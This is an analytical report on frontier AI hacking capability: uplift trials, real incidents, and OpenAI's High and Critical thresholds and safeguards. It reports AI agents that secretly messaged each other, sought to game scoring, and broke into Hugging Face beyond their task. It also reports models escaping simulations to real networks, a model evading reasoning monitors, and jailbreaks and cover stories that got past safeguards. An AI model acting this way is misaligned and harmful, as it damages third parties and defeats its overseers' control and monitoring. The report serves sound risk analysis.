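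CTFs mostly test breaking into systems, so a jump like OpenAI's might hardly affect this group. For spies who want data from one well-defended company after another, breaking in might take 90 of every 100 hours. The same threefold gain would cut the time per target from 100 hours to 40, so the spies could attack 2.5 times as many companies in the same time.

The bottleneck can also change. If a later model made exploring the network ten times as fast, the ransomware group would need only 19 hours per victim. A threefold gain in getting in would then raise the harm by 7.5% instead of 1.4%. A skill that adds little risk today may therefore add more once models improve at something else.

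Speed doesn't matter for people who can't complete an attack. If there were 1,000 active attackers and 100,000 people who would attack but don't know how, a tool that let 1% of the second group succeed would double the number of attackers. This is why researchers study uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it.

### RAND's trial with 157 people

The most direct evidence on uplift comes from an experiment that UK AISI commissioned from RAND, a non-profit research institute. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 people hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Some participants were novices and others had technical backgrounds, but none were meant to represent expert hackers. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to work with AI models,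 including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half to work without AI.

The challenges formed three complete attack chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast.

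Most of these differences weren't statistically significant, but the trial may have been too small to detect a real effect of AI. If each half included about 40 novices, which is a guess, the 95% margin of error for a difference in their completion rates could be as large as 22 points, so a true gain of 18 points could easily go undetected.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because AI gave people some of the basic skills and motivation to continue. It apparently didn't remove the later obstacles. The researchers recommend that future studies measure the bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

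Safeguards also hindered the participants with AI. Half of them had a request refused, and 40% of those, or about one in five of the whole AI group, needed at least three follow-ups.

RAND's second study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), had a very different result. The researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic tool in which Claude runs commands itself. With the 4.6 versions of Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, it solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process froze.

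So by April 2026, anyone who could install Claude Code could solve challenges that novices had failed to solve with the chatbots of August 2025. In the first study, a person had to understand the chatbot's advice, carry it out and decide what to do next. An agent does all of this itself, so the user's skill is no longer the bottleneck.

In the second study, though, the researchers ran the agents themselves instead of testing novices, so it's only a plausible inference that a beginner would get the same result. As with OpenAI's jump, better models and a better way of running them may both have contributed. In at least one case, a model also built on a different model's earlier progress, which saved time and money.

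In competitions, however, experienced teams seem to benefit most from AI agents. Hack The Box, which runs hacking contests, compared 120 teams that used agents with 958 that didn't. Experienced teams gained a lot from agents, but less-skilled teams had weaker results, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). In another Hack The Box contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*.

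Teams in these contests chose whether to use AI, so the comparison, unlike RAND's trial, can't separate the effect of the agents from differences between the teams. But it's a reminder that AI may add to risk by making capable attackers more productive, even if it creates few new attackers.

### An espionage campaign in 2025

Days before OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described hackers using Claude Code against real organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Claude Code automated 80–90% of the work, from reconnaissance to gathering the stolen data.

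The campaign shows that models could already do much of the labour of an intrusion before OpenAI reported its 76%. It is weaker evidence on whether they could replace skilled people, because the group had state backing and presumably its own experts. If those experts' time limited how many operations the group could run, handing over 80–90% of the work would let the same people run five to ten times as many. The real gain may have been smaller, because 80–90% of the tasks may have taken a smaller share of the hours, especially if the experts kept the slowest decisions for themselves.

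The case is clearer evidence about misuse. The hackers convinced Claude that they were a cybersecurity firm doing defensive testing, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. They had a motive, a publicly available model and a cover story that got past its safeguards, none of which a CTF score measures.

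### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an ExploitGym evaluation, with no criminal involved. OpenAI invited outside researchers to investigate, and they published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents running several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model known for its persistence. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages through a shared internal system and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

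Many of the first agents to look for a way to cheat had received one of ExploitGym's impossible tasks. Within hours, the group had worked out how to generate correct flags without hacking the targets. The agents believed the scoring program would check how they had got the flags, so they didn't use them. OpenAI hadn't switched on that check, so the flags would have passed. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and that they joined in despite recognising that the attack was outside their task.

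The intrusion is strong evidence of capability because Hugging Face's network was real, not a test environment. But few attackers could match the conditions. Hundreds of agents worked together on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI had turned off the filters used in its public products (Siddik, 2026, *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*). One success also isn't enough to estimate a success rate, since nobody knows how many similar companies would have kept the agents out.

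This case is almost no evidence of how often people will misuse models. But it shows that an attack can happen with no malicious person behind it, so the first term in the formula, the number of attackers, has to include agents that go beyond their instructions. Siddik also describes three incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, in which models working on CTFs reached the public internet and got into real organisations' systems, although they had been told the setting was an offline simulation.

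Wijk and colleagues' investigation had some important limits. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read over a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI also set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where their report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

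### Whether attacks have changed yet

Security specialists disagree about how much these capabilities have changed the threat to ordinary organisations. Adrian Sanabria, a security analyst who is among the more sceptical, argues in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) that real attacks are much simpler than most CTFs, because criminals want easy money rather than a challenge. They can still find plenty of victims by exploiting known flaws that are years old. As of September 2026, Sanabria had seen good evidence of attackers using AI to write phishing messages, copy websites and carry out parts of an attack, but no increase in the use of zero-days.

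In the terms of the worked example, Sanabria is saying that finding new flaws isn't the bottleneck for most criminals. If so, better performance on hard puzzles would do little to increase ordinary crime. But Sanabria expects criminals to adopt AI quickly if it can carry out a whole attack for them, since that would save them work.

In June, Epoch AI examined whether people had exaggerated Claude Mythos Preview's abilities. It found a large improvement in building exploits but was less sure about finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had given the model to selected companies so that they could secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record rose to 2.4 times the 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. The rise may partly reflect greater spending, because Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models.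 Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

The maintainers of curl, heavily checked software for transferring data, had already used several AI tools to look for flaws. Mythos Preview found only one more, of low severity, and reported four others that weren't real. Still, Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities weren't just hype. It expected that if such abilities became widely available, organisations would need to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks.

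Booz Allen, a US government contractor, sees a much sharper break. Its report *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) says AI hacking "crossed a critical threshold" this year. The company tested 18 models on a realistic corporate network and found that 17 could get in, but only Claude Mythos could carry out the full attack. Less than a week later, it updated its results to add a second model that could, GPT-6 Astra. The company recommends that the United States invest quickly in AI for both attack and defence. It could profit from that investment, so its broader claims need more caution than its test results.

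Sanabria replies that the test probably had no defenders and that Booz Allen didn't say what the attacks cost. The cost objection has since become weaker, because a typical takeover of UK AISI's Zero Energy range by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The missing defenders are still a problem. Booz Allen also points to three real operations: the 2025 espionage campaign, the Hugging Face intrusion and a reported attack by suspected Chinese actors on government organisations in an Asian country. None is an ordinary criminal attack, so they are compatible with Sanabria's view of what most criminals do.

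The NCSC, which has less to sell, also now describes a large change. It published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on 1 December, after the Zero Energy results. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its main judgements. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic security standards. It adds that defenders could probably detect such attacks, and that the Zero Energy results don't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

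A month earlier, British officials had said that experts hadn't yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. This is limited support for Sanabria, because developers had restricted access to some of the strongest models, victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and attacks may take months to come to light.

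These views are compatible, because models can have become far better at hacking while most criminals, who were limited by other things, have barely changed what they do. It is less clear what happens once cheap agents can also handle the slow parts of an attack. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects the danger to come from old weaknesses that AI can exploit on a much larger scale, and warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. On this view, Sanabria is right that criminals can rely on old flaws, but the number left to exploit would make cheap automation more dangerous.

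### Faster discovery and slow patching

Defenders have already gained a lot from the same models. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said the British government was using them to discover vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find (Witts, 2026, *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*). Martin reports that one government project found hundreds of possible security problems, some of them critical, in live systems. In one month, the developers of the Linux kernel patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities.

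But a patch protects only those who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw is. Suppose a software maker releases a patch, and attackers need 30 days to turn it into a working exploit. The table shows how long three organisations are exposed, and how that changes if AI cuts the attackers' time to one day.

| The organisation installs the patch after | Days exposed when an exploit takes 30 days | Days exposed when an exploit takes 1 day |
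|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | 0 |
| 35 days | 5 | 34 |
| 2 years | 700 | 729 |

The organisation that patches after 35 days is exposed for almost seven times as long as before. The one that waits two years was already an easy target, and its exposure grows by only 4%. Better exploit-building therefore harms moderately careful organisations most, at least until attackers have enough time or automation to reach more of the careless ones. The NCSC now asks for patches on internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, which would keep an organisation's exposure close to that in the first row.

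Many organisations can't easily do this. A hospital or factory may have to test each update to make sure it doesn't stop important equipment, and AI is increasing the number of updates. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warns that more vulnerabilities and faster patching could themselves cause disruption if organisations' testing and recovery processes can't keep up (quoted in Whitehouse, 2026, *CTO at NCSC Summary*).

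Safeguards on AI models can slow defenders too. After the July intrusion, commercial models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attackers' commands because the models' filters couldn't distinguish investigators from criminals, according to Siddik.

It is not yet clear whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in the long run. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that the best models may become so expensive to run that defenders can't afford to check all their systems, while an attacker needs to examine only a small part. The NCSC expects defenders to keep the structural advantage, since they can monitor and change their own networks, but warns that they will need investment and clear direction to use it. Each argument could hold for different organisations, because a large bank could pay for constant checks that a small supplier couldn't afford.

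UK AISI's work suggests that downloadable models trail the best ones by four to six months, so the NCSC expects them to reach similar hacking ability during 2027. An organisation that needs two years to replace an outdated system will still be running it when anyone can download a model with that ability.

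## How OpenAI applied its threshold from one model to the next

Before a model's release, nobody can measure how much harm it will do, so AI companies base their safeguards on its capabilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI says a High model could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", while a Critical one could open up "unprecedented new pathways". A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

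### The definitions of High and Critical

OpenAI names two ways a model could remove the bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations and so count as High in cybersecurity:

- It automates "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets".
- It automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A hardened target is a system whose owners have set it up to resist attack, for example by installing patches and closing unneeded services. The definition doesn't specify how much of this makes a target "reasonably" hardened.

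Critical also has two conditions, and OpenAI counts a model as Critical if it meets either:

- It can find and build working zero-day exploits, "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

OpenAI has worded the High threshold in different ways, and a model could meet one version but not the other. In its December 2025 statement, OpenAI said High models could develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Assisting is a much lower bar than automating a whole operation, but a zero-day against a well-defended system is a higher bar than an "operationally relevant" vulnerability, which could be an old flaw.

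Both levels concern sustained campaigns, such as spying or disrupting infrastructure. OpenAI treats phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware as a separate category of conventional abuse. A model that only made ordinary cybercrime cheaper might therefore do a lot of damage without counting as High.

### Three skills and three tests

OpenAI studied past incidents that caused severe harm through either of the two High routes. It found that each had required three skills, and it chose a test for each:

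| Skill | Test | How a model gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering advanced exploits that are useful in real operations | Professional CTFs | At least one success in 12 attempts |
| Automating an attack from start to finish | OpenAI's cyber range | At least one success in 16 attempts |
| Operating consistently, to do damage at scale or avoid discovery | CVE-Bench | Average success rate of single attempts |

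CVE-Bench is the only one of the benchmarks on which a model scores lower for failing most of its attempts. OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges because it had trouble getting the other six to work on its own systems. By February 2026, it was giving models three attempts at each challenge.

Each test also leaves out something important. CTFs cover only part of an intrusion, as OpenAI acknowledges. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws matter less to an attacker than those in an operating system. OpenAI's range is more realistic, but it has no defenders and less clutter than a real network.

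OpenAI therefore calls excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Each test has a canary threshold, and OpenAI rules out High for a model that scores below the threshold on any one test, however well it does on the other two. A model that passes all three could be High, but the tests alone can't establish that it is.

This rule assumes that the tests draw out the model's full ability, because a failure caused by a poor harness doesn't show that the model lacks a skill. It also assumes that the model has to supply all three skills itself. That is reasonable for a fully automated attack, but a human expert could make up for an inconsistent model by checking its work, and together they might carry out operations that neither could manage alone.

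OpenAI hasn't published the threshold scores, and it doesn't apply them mechanically. Its Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reviews the results along with other evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership.

### Three models below High

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model that scored 76%, was the first to go through all three tests. According to OpenAI, its performance on both the CTF and CVE-Bench tests was strong but below the threshold for potentially High capability. OpenAI singled out a lack of consistency in explaining why the model fell short.

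GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did much better on the range than its predecessors. It passed all four older scenarios for which OpenAI reported results, while GPT-5-Codex passed two, GPT-5.1 one and GPT-5 none. It also passed two of four new scenarios, partly completed a third and failed the hardest, which required controlling a machine through an unreliable connection and then gaining administrator privileges on it.

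The Safety Advisory Group recommended against classifying the model as High, but it still gave advice on elicitation in outside tests and asked for harder cyber tests and faster investment in safeguards. It also suggested considering whether cyber harm could arise in ways other than the two in the framework. OpenAI expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future", and three weeks later it announced that it would plan as though each new model could cross it.

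GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both released in December 2025, also stayed below High. GPT-5.2-Codex had the best CTF result yet, but OpenAI said it "did not meet the level of operational consistency required for High".

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the precautionary High

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. But the model was the first to pass the thresholds on all three tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule it out.

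| | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional CTFs | 76% | Higher | Same as GPT-5.2-Codex |
| CVE-Bench | Below the threshold | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber range (15 scenarios) | 60% | 53% | 80% |
| Decision | Below High | Below High | Treated as High |

OpenAI kept the same classification after the threefold jump in CTF scores, but changed it at a launch where the CTF score was flat. Because a model has to pass every test to be classified as High, its classification changes only when it passes the last one it had been failing. The 76% model was below the threshold on at least two tests, so even a perfect CTF score wouldn't have made it High.

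If OpenAI didn't move the CTF threshold between November and February, the threshold was above 76% and no higher than GPT-5.3-Codex's score. GPT-5.2-Codex had the same score as GPT-5.3-Codex, so it had presumably passed the CTF test in December, and the CTF results could no longer affect the decision in February.

The improvement that did change the decision is hard to see in the test scores. OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency, which it measures with CVE-Bench. If OpenAI relied on that test alone, the threshold was somewhere between 87% and 90%. Each model made three attempts at each of 34 challenges, so the gap between them comes to about three successes out of 102. Assuming independent attempts, the 95% margin of error is about nine percentage points, so chance could easily have put the two models on opposite sides of the threshold. OpenAI described their performance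 as comparable, though it may also have considered mistakes that the models made on the other tests.

The range shows a bigger difference. GPT-5.3-Codex passed five scenarios that GPT-5.2-Codex had failed, and failed one that the older model had passed. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this lopsided, in either direction, about 22% of the time. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a tougher comparison than GPT-5.2-Codex, because it had passed nine scenarios, including two of those five.

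The remaining three were new for any of the models in the comparison, and OpenAI gave more weight to how GPT-5.3-Codex solved them than to the percentages:

- In one scenario, the model had to notice that a server was running an altered program, find a copy, work out how it functioned and exploit it. Earlier models had succeeded only when OpenAI gave them key technical details.
- In another, it completed the task with the unreliable connection that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed in November. The attack itself was fairly simple, but the model had to keep testing which channels worked and recover when one stopped.
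- The third relied on a vulnerability from 2025 that OpenAI had expected models to look up online. GPT-5.3-Codex found it without web access by probing the service directly.

These solutions are better evidence of planning and persistence than a rise of a few points on a puzzle test. But they don't show that the model could repeat them, because one success in 16 attempts counted as a pass.

OpenAI also reported inconsistently which model solved a scenario called Leaked Token. It listed GPT-5.2-Codex in its results table but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the accompanying text. The percentages match the table. OpenAI discovered an unintended weakness in the scenario around the release of GPT-5.2-Codex and later fixed it. If GPT-5.2-Codex passed only because of that weakness, its score should be 47% instead of 53%.

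Irregular's tests gave OpenAI reasons to doubt that GPT-5.3-Codex was High. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of longer attacks. On Irregular's shorter challenges, it did no better than GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had kept below High:

| Irregular's average success rates | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
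| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

Weak elicitation is a less convincing explanation here than it was in November. Irregular gave GPT-5.3-Codex up to 1,000 turns, used compaction, and told it to continue when it gave up. The older models ran in a different harness, so the comparison isn't exact, but it doesn't suggest a large increase in ability.

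A score of zero on long attacks is strong evidence against the first route to High, which requires automating an entire operation. It is weaker evidence about the second, which is automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. When CAISI used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for unknown bugs in real software, the model was still producing new findings after more than 50 million tokens and tens of hours of work. A model could plausibly find and exploit vulnerabilities well enough to count as High while being unable to complete a long intrusion.

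OpenAI's decision is therefore easier to defend as a precaution than as a conclusion from test results. The evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was much more dangerous than GPT-5.2-Codex is weak, but by then OpenAI no longer had tests that could rule out the danger.

### Safeguards for a High model

The decision activated a set of safeguards that OpenAI had been preparing for months. Some, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, were already in its December statement. Others were new or more detailed:

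- A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity and passes them to a second model, which judges how risky they are.
- OpenAI tracks each account over time and can warn, restrict or ban the user. Human reviewers examine some of the most serious cases.
- Users must log in to get the model's full cyber capabilities. Those who often make high-risk requests have to verify their identity through the Trusted Access for Cyber programme to keep them.
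- Encryption isn't listed among the February measures, but OpenAI used access controls, network restrictions and monitoring to protect the model from theft.

Outside testers spent 1,375 hours on the safeguards and found six complete universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the monitor on many different harmful requests. UK AISI developed one in about ten hours. With up to 200 tries per request, it obtained a prohibited answer to 78% of the requests in a set OpenAI supplied. If all the requests were equally hard and the tries independent, each try would have worked less than 1% of the time. An attacker would therefore have had to retry many times, which account-level monitoring might detect.

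The monitor also raised many false alarms. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, it caught 89% of the high-risk or harmful responses, but only 24% of the responses it flagged were high-risk or harmful. Making a monitor more sensitive to catch more attackers will usually interrupt more defenders too.

These safeguards mainly protected against misuse by outside users. OpenAI acknowledged that a model with High cyber capability could also cause problems inside the company, for example by trying to copy itself or sabotage research. But its internal monitoring reviewed activity only after the fact, and OpenAI said such monitoring wouldn't be adequate if the framework required safeguards for internal use. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company had no robust test for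 that ability.

Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation that ran without the company's production safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says retrospective testing suggests those safeguards would have prevented the intrusion.

### From High to Critical

OpenAI kept its next models, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, at High. In July 2026, it gave the same classification to all three GPT-5.6 models, even the small GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI did consider the higher level, Critical. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, says that the company had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High rather than Critical.

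In the same announcement, OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in a new model, then called Astra. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, it acted before it had proof. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including during training.

By 1 September, OpenAI had gone further and said that Astra met the Critical threshold. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later. This was a stronger claim than OpenAI had made about GPT-5.3-Codex, and it relied on different evidence. Instead of using the CTFs and CVE-Bench, OpenAI asked the model to do something close to what the definition describes.

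In these tests, Astra received the source code of widely used, hardened software and instructions to break into it. Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they weren't allowed to offer ideas or steer the research. Astra could run up to 64 helper agents.

Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities in a web browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox, the barrier meant to keep a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. This took 29 hours, but the experts then discovered that the test version lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account in less than 12 hours.

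Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on automated and external tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Taking apart programs without their source code (SRE-Bench, best of four attempts) | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Escaping software restrictions like those in OpenAI's own systems (Sandbox Bench) | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Attacking real software and hardware (Irregular's FrontierCyber) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
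| Completing longer attacks (Irregular's CyScenarioBench) | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The browser and operating system results are much more direct evidence than any puzzle score because they involve zero-days in real products. OpenAI's conclusion is reasonable, but the definition uses the word "many", and its public evidence supports "several" better. OpenAI described two successful expert-led attacks. Irregular reported zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but it saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of its seven elite challenges.

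In December, AISI reported GPT-6 Astra's takeovers of the Zero Energy range, which are evidence for the other Critical condition. They are close to the "end-to-end" attack on a hardened target in the definition, except that the range had no human defenders.

The new classification delayed some of OpenAI's training. The company had already paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. It held back certain larger training runs for longer while it set stricter security requirements, and did not restart a major one until 28 August.

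OpenAI also limited what most customers could do with the released model. In its tests, Astra with the standard safeguards completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an exploit. It completed 92% with Daybreak Blue, a programme for approved defenders. The classification describes the model's underlying ability, and approved defenders can use far more of that ability than most customers can.

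Because an agent can also attack without a malicious user, OpenAI extended its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour to customers' use of Astra as an agent. It tested the model on simulated versions of the hardest ExploitGym tasks that included tempting opportunities to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

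OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card's finding that both new models meet the Critical threshold. GPT-6.2 Sol is the cheaper of the two, so within 11 weeks of the first Critical release, Critical capability was no longer limited to OpenAI's flagship.

The safeguards improved unevenly. OpenAI reported that the new models were worse at resisting jailbreaks, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters most, although for now it can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

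### Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

When OpenAI reported the jump in late 2025, the other two leading American developers handled cyber capability differently. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal cyber threshold that automatically required stronger safeguards. It listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, with expert assessment, testing and possibly restricted access for advanced models. This left more to the company's judgement than OpenAI's canary thresholds did.

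Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set a threshold, called a critical capability level, for models that help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm on a severe scale. OpenAI's High threshold instead depends on what a model can automate. Google DeepMind also used a lower alert threshold to warn that a model might be approaching the critical level. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold earlier in 2025, and the company responded with further assessment and preparation but didn't conclude that the model had reached the critical level.

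The main difference between Google DeepMind and OpenAI is how they respond to a warning before they have proof. Google DeepMind looked more closely after its alert, while OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High once the model had passed the warning thresholds. These comparisons apply to the 2025 policies, and companies often revise such documents.

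## What kind of score gain justifies stronger safeguards

A company has to decide on safeguards based on the probability that its model is dangerous, because if it waits for proof, someone may be harmed first. But if it reacts to every rising score, it will restrict many harmless models. It also has to weigh the harm that safeguards would prevent against their drawbacks. A jump in a test score mostly affects the estimated probability that the model is dangerous.

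### Ruling a capability out and ruling it in

Few tests are good at both ruling a capability out and ruling it in. A score rules a capability out if a model that had it would almost certainly have scored higher, and rules it in if a model that lacked it would almost certainly have scored lower.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. One of its examples is a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the test is much easier than real laboratory work, so a model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill. A higher score is only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and further testing is then needed.

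CTFs work in much the same way. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses them in an inability argument, a structured case that a model couldn't do unacceptable harm even without safeguards. The developer identifies the least demanding attacks that would do such harm, chooses simpler tasks to stand in for them, and shows that the model fails those tasks. The argument works only if the simpler tasks are good stand-ins and the tests draw out the model's full ability. *Safety Cases* (2024) adds that the model must stay incapable while in use, even if people modify it.

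Passing the simpler tasks doesn't show that a model can carry out a real attack, because it can be excellent at puzzles and still fail at everything they leave out.

### A worked example

Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model is dangerous. It runs a puzzle test that 95% of dangerous models and 40% of harmless ones would pass. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and 95 of those would pass. Of the 900 harmless models, 360 would pass. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a model that passes is dangerous:

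95 / (95 + 360) ≈ 21%

Only five of the 545 models that fail the puzzle test are dangerous, or about 1%. Failing is much stronger evidence that a model is safe than passing is that it is dangerous, because a fail divides the odds of danger by 12 while a pass multiplies them by only 2.4.

The next table compares this test with two others, again starting from 10%. In the second row, weak elicitation makes dangerous models fail half the time and harmless ones fail more often. The last row is a much harder test, such as breaking into a hardened product with a zero-day.

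| Test | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a pass | Chance of danger after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, good elicitation | 95% | 40% | 21% | 0.9% |
| Puzzles, weak elicitation | 50% | 20% | 22% | 6.5% |
| Zero-day in a hardened product | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6.3% |

Weak elicitation hardly changes what a pass means, but it makes a fail about seven times less reassuring. A pass on the hard test can still show that a model is dangerous, but a fail on it leaves more doubt than a fail on well-run puzzles.

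The starting probability matters as well. A pass on the well-run puzzle test would raise a starting probability of 2% to 5%, and one of 40% to 61%. So people who agree about a test result can still disagree about what to do.

A score gain matters mainly when the old score was reassuring and the new one isn't, so the size of the gain is a poor guide unless we also know the threshold for concern. If the company rules out danger below 70%, a rise from 68% to 72% increases the chance that the model is dangerous from about 1% to 21%. A rise from 10% to 30% triples the score but leaves it below the threshold.

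Several tests together are more informative than one. If a model passed three tests like the first one in the table, and the results were independent among dangerous models and among harmless ones, the chance that it is dangerous would rise to 60%. Real tests overlap, so the true figure would probably be lower. Two passes and a fail would leave a 5% chance, higher than if the model had taken one test and failed it. OpenAI's rule that one failed test rules out High therefore depends on its claim that a High model needs all three skills. If that is right, a High model would fail one of the tests much less than 5% of the time.

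### Costs and graded measures

A safeguard is worth applying when the probability of danger, multiplied by the harm the safeguard would prevent, exceeds its cost. The break-even probability is the cost divided by that harm. The figures here are invented, and each row assumes the measures above it are already in place.

| Measure | Cost | Harm avoided if the model is dangerous | Worthwhile above |
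|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing safeguards | £0.5 million | £100 million | 0.5% |
| Monitoring users | £9 million | £300 million | 3% |
| Giving full access only to vetted users | £30 million | £200 million | 15% |
| Delaying release | £210 million | £300 million | 70% |

If a model fails the puzzle test and the test was run well, only preparation is worthwhile. If elicitation was weak, the company should monitor users even after a fail. A pass justifies vetted access as well as monitoring, but delaying the release would require a result closer to the zero-day one.

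Nobody can fill in such a table reliably for a real model. Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative limit on risk because they think numbers would suggest a rigour that doesn't yet exist. But the cheap measures remain worthwhile even if the estimates contain quite large errors. If the company has overestimated every avoided harm by a factor of two, the probability needed to justify each measure doubles. Monitoring is still worthwhile at 21%, vetted access no longer is, and a delay never is.

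The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes how members of this industry body, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, manage cyber risk. Several already have tiered thresholds that trigger measures well before the risk becomes intolerable. Microsoft, for example, has four levels, from Low to Critical.

### Lead time

OpenAI said the safeguards it launched with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 took a "months-long" effort. A company that starts such work only when a model crosses the threshold must either delay the model for months or release it without the safeguards.

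Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of ten hours, and a company needs six months to build safeguards. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February 2026, it grows 2.4-fold in six months, so the company has to start building when the horizon is about four hours. With UK AISI's earlier estimate of eight months per doubling, it could wait until almost six hours. If it planned on eight months but the horizon actually doubled every 4.7, models would become dangerous three and a half months after it started, and the safeguards would be two and a half months late.

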